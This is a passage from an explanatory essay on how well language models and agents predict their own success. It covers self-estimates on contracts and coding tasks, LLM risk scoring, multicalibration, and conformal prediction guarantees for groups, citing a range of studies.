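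A model could therefore have a good reason to change its estimate only slightly, but that reason is weak here because the models were instructed to remember past failures and treat them as a sign of overconfidence. GPT-4.1's average estimate still hardly changed. Its profit stayed near zero, which means it failed about half of the contracts it accepted. All the models were still overconfident at the ninth contract, though some were much less so than at the start.

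A model's record also leaves out the contracts it declined, because it never learned whether it would have succeeded. If it declines mostly unsolvable tasks, its record will contain more successes than failures and will overstate its chance of success on contracts in general. The customs records in the Shonubi case had a similar gap.

### Earning more without telling tasks apart better

Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, although their AUROC had risen only slightly. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives these estimates for 100 contracts, half of them solvable:

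| Estimate | Solvable | Unsolvable | Profit if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 20 | $20 |
| 70% | 10 | 30 | −$20 |

If the model accepts every contract with an estimate above 50 percent, it accepts all 100 and earns nothing. If it accepts only those with estimates above 80 percent, it earns $20. The AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, because the estimates are the same. The model could already distinguish, to some extent, the tasks it would complete from those it would fail, but its estimates were so high that this ability never affected which contracts it accepted.

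Claude Sonnet 3.5 improved in this way. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, although its average estimate had fallen much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. An agent that maximizes average profit should accept a contract when the chance of success exceeds 50 percent. An agent that accepts only above 80 percent is behaving as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all the models' decisions fitted a threshold of this kind, and conclude that the models decided rationally, given estimates that were too high.

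The high thresholds have other possible explanations. The prompt's instruction to decline any contract on which the model was not confident may have raised the threshold directly. A model might also discount its own stated percentages after seeing several failures, and its decisions would then look the same as those of a risk-averse model with unchanged beliefs.

The design also made it hard for AUROC to improve. Because the researchers used every possible order, each sequence of eight results was followed by a solvable ninth task as often as by an unsolvable one. It was sensible for a model to become more confident after a run of successes and less confident after a run of failures, but these changes were unrelated to whether it could solve the ninth task. They would tend to lower the AUROC, which compares estimates across all the sequences. A model could still raise its AUROC by learning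 which kinds of task it fails, but eight results give it little evidence for that.

### Estimates during the work

The third experiment used longer tasks, in which an agent had to find and fix a fault in an existing software project. Ten OpenAI and Claude models attempted about 500 such repairs, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) per repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding.

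Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' discrimination rose at first, then fell below its starting level. Their confidence increased quickly on tasks they would complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap in confidence between the two groups widened and then narrowed. This would make sense if a failed repair looks to the agent much like a successful one, since in both cases it has found a plausible cause and changed some code. The useful reference class at that point is attempts that have reached a similar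 stage, but a model has no record of how often those succeed.

The number of steps an agent has taken can predict its success better than its own confidence does. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested two small models several times on the same tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. In the first few steps, the models' confidence separated tasks with an AUROC of about 0.83, but it separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with AUROCs of only 0.61 and 0.46. Over all steps, confidence separated attempts with an AUROC of 0.65 for both models, while a rule based only on the number of steps taken reached 0.75 for one and 0.68 for the other.

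*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder repairs. One agent attempted each of 100 tasks, and another agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. After seeing the finished repairs, GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73 percent success on average, when the true rate was 35 percent. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77 percent against a true rate of 22 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61 percent against 27 percent. For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, but with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

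Confidence fell during the work in this study, whereas it had risen for the Claude Sonnet models in the earlier one. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was below its true success rate. The fall was slightly larger for successful attempts than for failed ones, so a falling estimate did not predict failure. The prompts may explain the difference, because Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent look for signs of confusion in another agent's work.

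The models' predictions were unreliable even when they agreed. Before the work began, all three models made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87 percent of tasks, and only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Asking the judging agent to look for bugs made it less overconfident, but a statistical correction worked better for GPT. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into the observed success rate. This cut the average gap between the two from 42 points to one, while the bug-hunting prompt cut it to 30. The correction is easy to apply with a record of past results, but predicting 35 percent for every task would also be calibrated on these 100 tasks, and neither method would help someone choose between tasks.

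### Terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their success on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. Two of the models were small enough to run on a personal computer. The third, GLM-5.2, is one of the strongest models with public weights.

| Model | Standard tasks: predicted | Standard tasks: actual | Harder tasks: predicted | Harder tasks: actual |
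|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | 63% | 22% |

Overconfidence ranged from 13 to 38 points on the standard tasks and from 15 to 41 on the harder ones. The models gave lower estimates for the harder tasks. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points on them, and its average estimate fell by about 22. Most of the error was already present in the models' estimates for the standard tasks.

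Each model's own success rate would have been a better forecast than its estimates, though someone would have had to measure that rate first. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of tasks, predicting p every time gives a Brier score of at most p(1 − p). On the standard tasks, that maximum is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. The models' estimates scored 0.21, 0.30 and 0.40.

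On one task, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated their own chance of success at 88 percent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The estimate was reasonable for GLM-5.2, and might be for strong AI models in general, but it was far too high for Qwen3.5-9B. On another task, the estimates reflected the difference between the models. Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18 percent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96 percent and succeeded 29 times.

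### Asking about effort

Asking a model about something other than its confidence may give a more useful answer. In *Beyond Confidence* (May 2026), Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues had 12 models rate seven things from 1 to 10 after each answer, including their confidence, how much effort the task took, how able they were to do it and how pleasant it was. The 38 kinds of task ranged from mathematics to recognising emotions.

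Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best of the seven ratings had an AUROC seven to ten points higher than confidence on average. This overstates the advantage somewhat, because the researchers chose the best rating for each model after seeing the results, and confidence was one of the candidates. But effort also added more information to confidence than any other rating did, so the finding does not depend only on that choice. Effort worked best on reasoning tasks, and confidence or ability worked best on factual recall.

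These ratings came after the task, too late to help decide whether to attempt it. In a separate test, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked models to reflect before answering and allowed them to decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 28 percent of hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35 percent if it first reflected on its confidence and 39 percent if it first reflected on effort. Reflection made almost no difference for Gemini 3 Flash.

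Asking a model to rate effort can improve discrimination between tasks it will complete and tasks it will fail. But to turn a rating of seven into a probability, someone has to decide which earlier tasks to count and look up how often the model succeeded on those it rated seven.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Self-estimates would be especially valuable if a model had information about itself that no outside observer could get. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found evidence that models have such information. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict simple features of its own answers, such as the second letter or whether a number would be even, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted the features of its own answers correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted them correctly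 31.8 percent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o was correct about its own answers 49.4 percent of the time and Llama was correct about GPT-4o's answers 36.6 percent of the time, so a difference in general ability cannot explain both results.

Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it how its own answers had changed. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35 percent of the time and its old behaviour 22 percent. The researchers suggest that a model may internally simulate its answer and then identify the feature it was asked to predict.

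Critics doubt that this requires any special access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in ways that give one an advantage without introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work which found that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is no larger than this similarity effect would produce. On this view, the advantage comes from having a closer reference class. In support of special access, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helps to predict its behaviour more than an explanation by a model from another family, even a stronger one.

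In Binder's experiments, models' advantage in predicting their own behavior was limited to short answers. Models predicted the main character of a story they would write no better than if they had always guessed the most common one. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer. A coding agent's success depends on dozens of steps and on how the software responds, which a model probably can't simulate before it begins.

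Research on predicting correct answers, which is closer to what agents need to do, has mostly found that models have no advantage in predicting their own. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict which questions in a test of academic subjects Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6 percent of the time and Qwen's 78.2 percent. When the models were also shown the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly itself.

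*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its tests, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75 to 80 percent of questions. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's, which can hide any knowledge a model has of itself. The researchers therefore looked separately at the questions where only one model was right. They trained simple classifiers to predict a model's success from the internal activity of that model or another as it read the question. Classifiers using the model's own activity were about 5 percent better than those using another model's on factual questions, but no better on mathematics.

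This is plausible, since models differ in which facts they have stored, while a hard mathematical problem tends to be hard for all of them. But the percentage a model states may not reflect its internal activity, so a user who simply asks the model may not get the advantage even on factual questions. The advantage also matters only for the quarter or fifth of questions on which two models differ.

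### Whose record to use

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) directly compared sources of information about a model. They used nine evaluations, which covered areas such as academic knowledge, flattery of users and cheating on tests. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For each evaluation, they measured how a model's results varied between conditions, such as different academic subjects, and how well each source predicted this variation. The table gives correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

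| Source of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Academic subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the test | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, given its own past results | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Another model, given the same results | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| The model, given the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The average of other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

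Models predicted no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. A different model also made better use of a model's past results than that model did itself. Frontier models were no better than small ones at identifying what set them apart from other models, though the experiment could not rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar think that models have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text, and that asking about "you" mainly biases their answers in their own favor.

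In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) describe a case that fits this explanation. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 how often its solution to a programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions. It answered 92 percent, explaining that one of them was the "most common choice" for such problems. In five attempts, it called one of the functions once. Its answer may have been a fair estimate for programmers' solutions in general, which are a different reference class from its own.

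The text about AI in a model's training data also mostly describes older models, because it was written before the model's release. A new coding agent that based its predicted success rate on such text would probably underestimate itself, since older agents could do less. The agents in these experiments overestimated themselves, so outdated text is unlikely to be the main cause of their errors. It might matter more for a model that has improved suddenly at one kind of work.

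Other models' results are the best source in the table for judging which tasks are hard. They can still give the wrong success rate despite a correlation of 0.83, because a weak model and a strong one can do worst on the same subjects. Estimating a model's success rate therefore also requires its own record. Suppose similar agents complete 80 percent of website repairs and 40 percent of database repairs, and a new agent has done ten points better than they did on the tasks it has attempted so far. Sensible starting estimates would be 90 and 50 percent, revised as the agent's own results come in.

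Other models' results are a poor guide when models differ more in character than in ability. In one test of whether agents break their rules, the average of the other models correlated at −0.09 with the target model's behaviour. In such cases, only the model's own record is likely to help predict what it will do.

Xiao and colleagues trained one small model on the combined results of eight models. It predicted whether each model's answers were correct better than a predictor trained on that model's results alone, by 2.2 percentage points on average. Part of this gain came from what the models had in common, but including the name of the model that gave each answer also helped. In one version, removing the name lowered accuracy from 79 to 76 percent. The combined predictor also did well on two models that were not in its training data.

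The predictor was less reliable on new kinds of questions. After training on academic subjects, it could still separate right from wrong answers to trivia questions, but its probabilities were off by about ten percentage points on average, compared with two for a predictor trained on trivia. Adjusting it with about 700 trivia questions reduced the error to three points. Predicting a new agent's success from other models' records therefore still requires some results from the kind of work the agent will do.

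## Language models as risk scorers: how far a track record carries

A language model can also act as a risk scorer. The user describes a person in words, asks whether that person will repay a loan or return to hospital, and takes the probability the model gives to "yes". This is attractive because it requires no records of past cases, but without them the user cannot check the probabilities. The obvious substitute is the model's track record on similar tasks.

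Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested how good a substitute that is. They took 31 datasets on subjects such as medicine, credit and taxi rides, converted up to 1,000 rows of each into text, and asked four models a yes-or-no question about every row without showing them any solved examples. They also hid other columns one at a time and had the models predict those from the rest, which made 316 tasks in all.

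GPT-4o-mini's median AUROC on the datasets' main questions was 0.72, but its AUROC ranged from 0.43, which is worse than chance, to 0.91. Results differed greatly even within medicine. In this table, the calibration gap is the average distance between predicted probabilities and observed rates, in percentage points.

| Question | GPT-4o-mini: AUROC | GPT-4o-mini: gap | GPT-4o: AUROC | GPT-4o: gap |
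|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this critically ill patient die in hospital? | 0.89 | 14 | 0.92 | 9 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | 0.88 | 25 | 0.90 | 20 |
| Is this breast lump malignant? | 0.81 | 57 | 0.99 | 4 |
| Will this diabetic patient be readmitted within 30 days? | 0.50 | 10 | 0.49 | 13 |

The last question is close to the one the hospital asked about Alice, and all four models did about as well as guessing on it. If a hospital relied on GPT-4o to predict readmissions because it predicts deaths well, it would send its nurses out more or less at random.

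GPT-4o-mini's predictions about breast lumps ranked patients fairly well but badly misestimated how many lumps were malignant. Ren and colleagues often found this pattern, with scores too high or too low for nearly everyone in a dataset. The scores seemed to reflect which facts raise a risk but not the base rate. This error is fairly easy to correct, since a clinic may know what share of its patients have an outcome even without detailed records.

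### Three ways to guess how a model will do

Differences between datasets accounted for only 19 percent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUROC and 13 percent of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's. The rest was between tasks on the same dataset, so a model's good average on a dataset is a poor guide to how it will do on a new question about the same data. This matters for researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents, because they may check a model on questions people have already answered and then trust it on a new one.

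Part of the variation arises because some columns are hard for anyone to predict. To allow for this, Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of a conventional model trained on the real answers. Differences between datasets then accounted for 53 percent of the variation for GPT-4o-mini and 48 percent for Llama, so the models do predict some subjects better than others. But someone deciding whether to use a prediction needs it to be accurate, however hard the task.

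When the models rated their own skill from a description of the task, the ratings were almost unrelated to results for the three weaker models and somewhat related for GPT-4o. The tests of coding agents' in-advance confidence found no general improvement in self-knowledge with ability, so GPT-4o's advantage here may not reflect a wider pattern. For all four models, average success at predicting a dataset's other columns was also a poor guide to results.

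The best guide to how well a model did on a task was how widely its risk scores varied from person to person. This spread explained 61 percent of the variation in GPT-4o's results on the main questions, and 27 percent of the variation in Llama's. A model that cannot tell people apart often gives them all about the same score. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. There were clear exceptions, and Ren and colleagues recommend the measure only for ruling out unpromising tasks before testing the others against real outcomes.

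### Calibrated on a benchmark, wrong on every topic

A good calibration record can also hide large differences between topics. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions, half about the capitals of American states and half asking for citations to academic papers, and always states 90 percent confidence. It gets 990 of the capitals right (99 percent) and 810 of the citations (81 percent). Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, so it is perfectly calibrated across the full set of questions, but it is underconfident by nine points about capitals and overconfident by nine points about citations. A scholar who uses it only for citations will find 19 errors in every 100 answers, rather than the 10 that its stated confidence implies.

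Even the overall figure holds only for this mix of questions. If nine questions in ten were about citations, the model would be right 0.9 × 81 + 0.1 × 99 = 82.8 percent of the time, and its 90 percent estimate would be too high on average. Likewise, the prices set by Venn's insurers were right only while the mix of customers stayed the same.

### Adjusting confidence by kind of question

The example of capitals and citations comes from *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, in which Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) proposed correcting a model's confidence separately for different kinds of question. Their method, multicalibration, requires a list of groups. Hospital records have columns such as age that can define groups, but a question is just text. The researchers therefore created groups either by having a program cluster questions by meaning or by asking the language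 model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it required high-school knowledge.

The researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true" as its initial confidence. They then corrected these confidence scores using questions with known answers. Many groups contained few questions, so the corrections tended to overfit. To limit this, the researchers corrected larger sets of answers at a time and stopped when the error on separate questions no longer fell.

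On law questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 36 points to 9. In mathematics it fell from about 40 to 15. But a single correction for all questions, with no groups, did nearly as well, lowering the Brier score on MMLU from 0.305 to 0.228, compared with 0.224 for the best method with groups. Most of the benefit therefore came from fixing an error shared across subjects.

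Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, gained more from grouping answers when they also grouped them by how the model had reasoned. A second model read each chain of reasoning and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or seriously considered two different answers. The table gives Brier scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MMLU, a harder version of it, and two tests of factual recall.

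| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| The same for all questions | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| *Answers that were right* | *83%* | *75%* | *62%* | *21%* |

Assigning every answer a confidence of 83 percent, Qwen's overall accuracy on MMLU, would score 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. The general correction scored hardly better, so it added little to the base rate on MMLU. The groups added information about which answers to trust.

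In one example, using computer security questions on which the topic-corrected confidence was between 70 and 80 percent, confidence closely matched accuracy on average: average confidence was 76 percent, and 75 percent of the answers were right. However, the model was right only 50 percent of the time when it had seriously considered several answers, compared with 91 percent otherwise. These figures come from fewer than 100 answers, and the researchers chose the case as an illustration, so the usual gap is probably smaller. The improvement in Brier scores on all four tests is better evidence that such gaps are common.

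Any list of groups can leave out one that matters. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Llama 3 is calibrated only in English, so grouping questions by topic would not protect someone who asks in Swahili. A less obvious group is questions with several right answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested models on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers, and found that models were more accurate when there were more right answers, but their measured confidence was lower. A model that alternates between several right answers looks unsure. Methods that worked well on questions with one right answer failed when the test also included questions with several.

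### Moving a correction to another test

Fedorova and colleagues also fitted corrections on one test and used them on another. A topic correction fitted on PopQA worsened the Brier score on MMLU from 0.233, with no correction, to 0.432. Qwen gets only 21 percent of PopQA right, so the correction sharply lowered its confidence, and it did the same on MMLU, where 83 percent of the answers were right. Moving a correction between similar tests did much less harm. One fitted on MMLU-Pro scored 0.142 on MMLU, compared with 0.127 for one fitted on MMLU itself.

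Corrections based only on the model's reasoning carried over better than topic corrections in all twelve pairings of the tests. This makes sense if an expression of doubt is a similar warning sign in history and in chemistry. But the reasoning-based correction from PopQA scored 0.240 on MMLU, slightly worse than leaving the model's confidence unchanged. It is therefore worth checking a correction on at least a small sample of the new questions before reusing it.

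### Answer sets that contain the truth 90 percent of the time

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a corrected probability, and makes the set large enough to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Its simplest form, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a multiple-choice test and a rate of 90 percent:

1. Take 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model.
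2. Give each question a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score is at most 0.7, meaning every answer to which the model gives at least 30 percent.

If the model gives four answers probabilities of 50, 35, 10 and 5 percent, the set contains the first two. With n questions and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up to a whole number.

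The method requires the new question to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, the same condition de Finetti used. If it is, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right answer. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated, although a bad model will produce large sets.

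This guarantee holds on average over all cases. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, and the range is right for 95 percent of patients. If 5 percent of patients are under 25, the guarantee could still hold with a wrong range for every one of them and a right range for everyone else.

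### Why no method can promise this to each patient

Patients would prefer a conditional guarantee, under which the range has a 95 percent chance of being right for people with exactly their characteristics. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide this without assumptions about the data. When characteristics vary continuously, as weight does, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. The difficulty is that no earlier patient matches Alice exactly, which is also why her narrowest class was empty. Unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, we cannot rule out from the records that she is an exception.

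Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise could be kept, such as 95 percent success in every group that contains at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to keep it is to aim for 99.5 percent success overall. The ranges are then wrong for 0.5 percent of patients, and even if all of those belong to one group containing a tenth of patients, the ranges are still right for 95 percent of that group. But such ranges are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if the promise has to cover every possible group of that size.

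That result is less discouraging than it sounds, because "every possible group" includes groups of patients who have nothing in common, and a patient mostly wants the range to be reliable for people like her. Barber and colleagues show that guarantees become feasible for a restricted collection of groups, but someone has to choose those groups.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

If the chosen groups do not overlap, one can simply calibrate each separately. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a way to handle overlapping groups. Each case gets its own threshold, which is the sum of an adjustment for every group it belongs to, much as the hospital's linear regression added points for age and for diabetes. They proved that if there are k groups and n past cases, then in a group containing a share s of the population, the chance that the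 set contains the truth lies between

1 − α and 1 − α + k / [(n + 1)s].

A randomized version achieves exactly 1 − α in every group. Both versions assume that past and new cases come independently from the same population, but they assume nothing about how outcomes depend on characteristics.

With ten groups, 10,000 past cases and a target of 90 percent, the success rate in a group containing 5 percent of people will be between 90 and 92 percent. With only 1,000 cases, the upper limit exceeds 100 percent. The guarantee of at least 90 percent still holds, but the method could meet it by using needlessly large sets.

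Suppose the hospital calibrates separately on diabetics over 70, Alice's group, and has only four of them. The threshold should be the 0.9 × (4 + 1) = 4.5th smallest score, rounded up to the fifth, but there are only four scores. By convention, the threshold is then set to infinity, so Alice's prediction set contains both "returns" and "does not return". The hospital needs at least nine such patients before a set with a 90 percent guarantee can exclude either outcome.

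The guarantee from Gibbs and colleagues also holds when the mix of the chosen groups changes. If capitals and citations were both among those groups, the sets would still succeed 90 percent of the time after most users switched to citations. The guarantee would not hold if a group itself changed, for example if users switched to citations from a field where the model does worse.

In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) instead use a program to learn the groups from the calibration data. This can reveal differences nobody thought of, but the learned groups may not be the ones a hospital or court has a duty to protect.

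### Tests on language models

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) divided MMLU questions into 17 subjects, then calibrated conformal prediction on one subject and tested it on another. They did this for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects with 16 open models. The target was for 90 percent of the prediction sets to contain the correct answer. Every model fell well below that target on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half.

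Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. They train a classifier to tell the two subjects' questions apart, and give a high weight to calibration questions that it can't easily distinguish from the new subject's. This raised the median success rate for all 16 models, with the largest gains where the standard method had done worst, and made the answer sets only modestly larger. The method requires a batch of questions from the new subject, but not their answers.

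The method assumes that a model's errors are similar on questions with similar meanings. That is often reasonable, but Ren and colleagues' results are a reason for caution. Their tasks on the same dataset used almost the same text about the same people, with only the hidden column changed, yet the models did very well on some tasks and very badly on others. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that if errors change sharply between subjects, the old questions contain little information about the new ones.

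Other tests found smaller problems. In a language task from *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the standard method roughly met its target when the mix of groups changed, though its results varied more than those of a method designed for such changes. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a model on school mathematics problems and tested it on increasingly different benchmarks, up to graduate-level science. The model's success rate stayed above the theoretical minimum on every benchmark, but that minimum falls as the questions become less similar to the calibration problems. Staying above it is therefore a weaker result than meeting the original target of 88 percent.

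### The same easy question, asked again

A record may not even carry over to a slightly different version of the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change things like the wording, objects or layout.

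The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. When a family of prompts counted as solved only if the model was right on every variation and every repeated try, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Some drop is expected because every answer has to be right. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get 16 answers in a row right (four tries at each of four prompts) only 61 percent of the time. The actual average of 86 percent is much higher, which suggests that errors are concentrated in certain families. A 97 percent score therefore greatly overstates a model's reliability on tasks like those and understates it on most others.

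Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A user who asks only about text would be better served by the models' results on text than by either overall figure. The single-try rate is the right measure for someone who asks a question once, but a company that wants to automate the same check on thousands of photographs needs the model to be right every time.

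Both figures come from an unusual set of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries. As with Epoch AI's test on its own work, this selection probably makes the success rates lower than they would be on easy questions in general.
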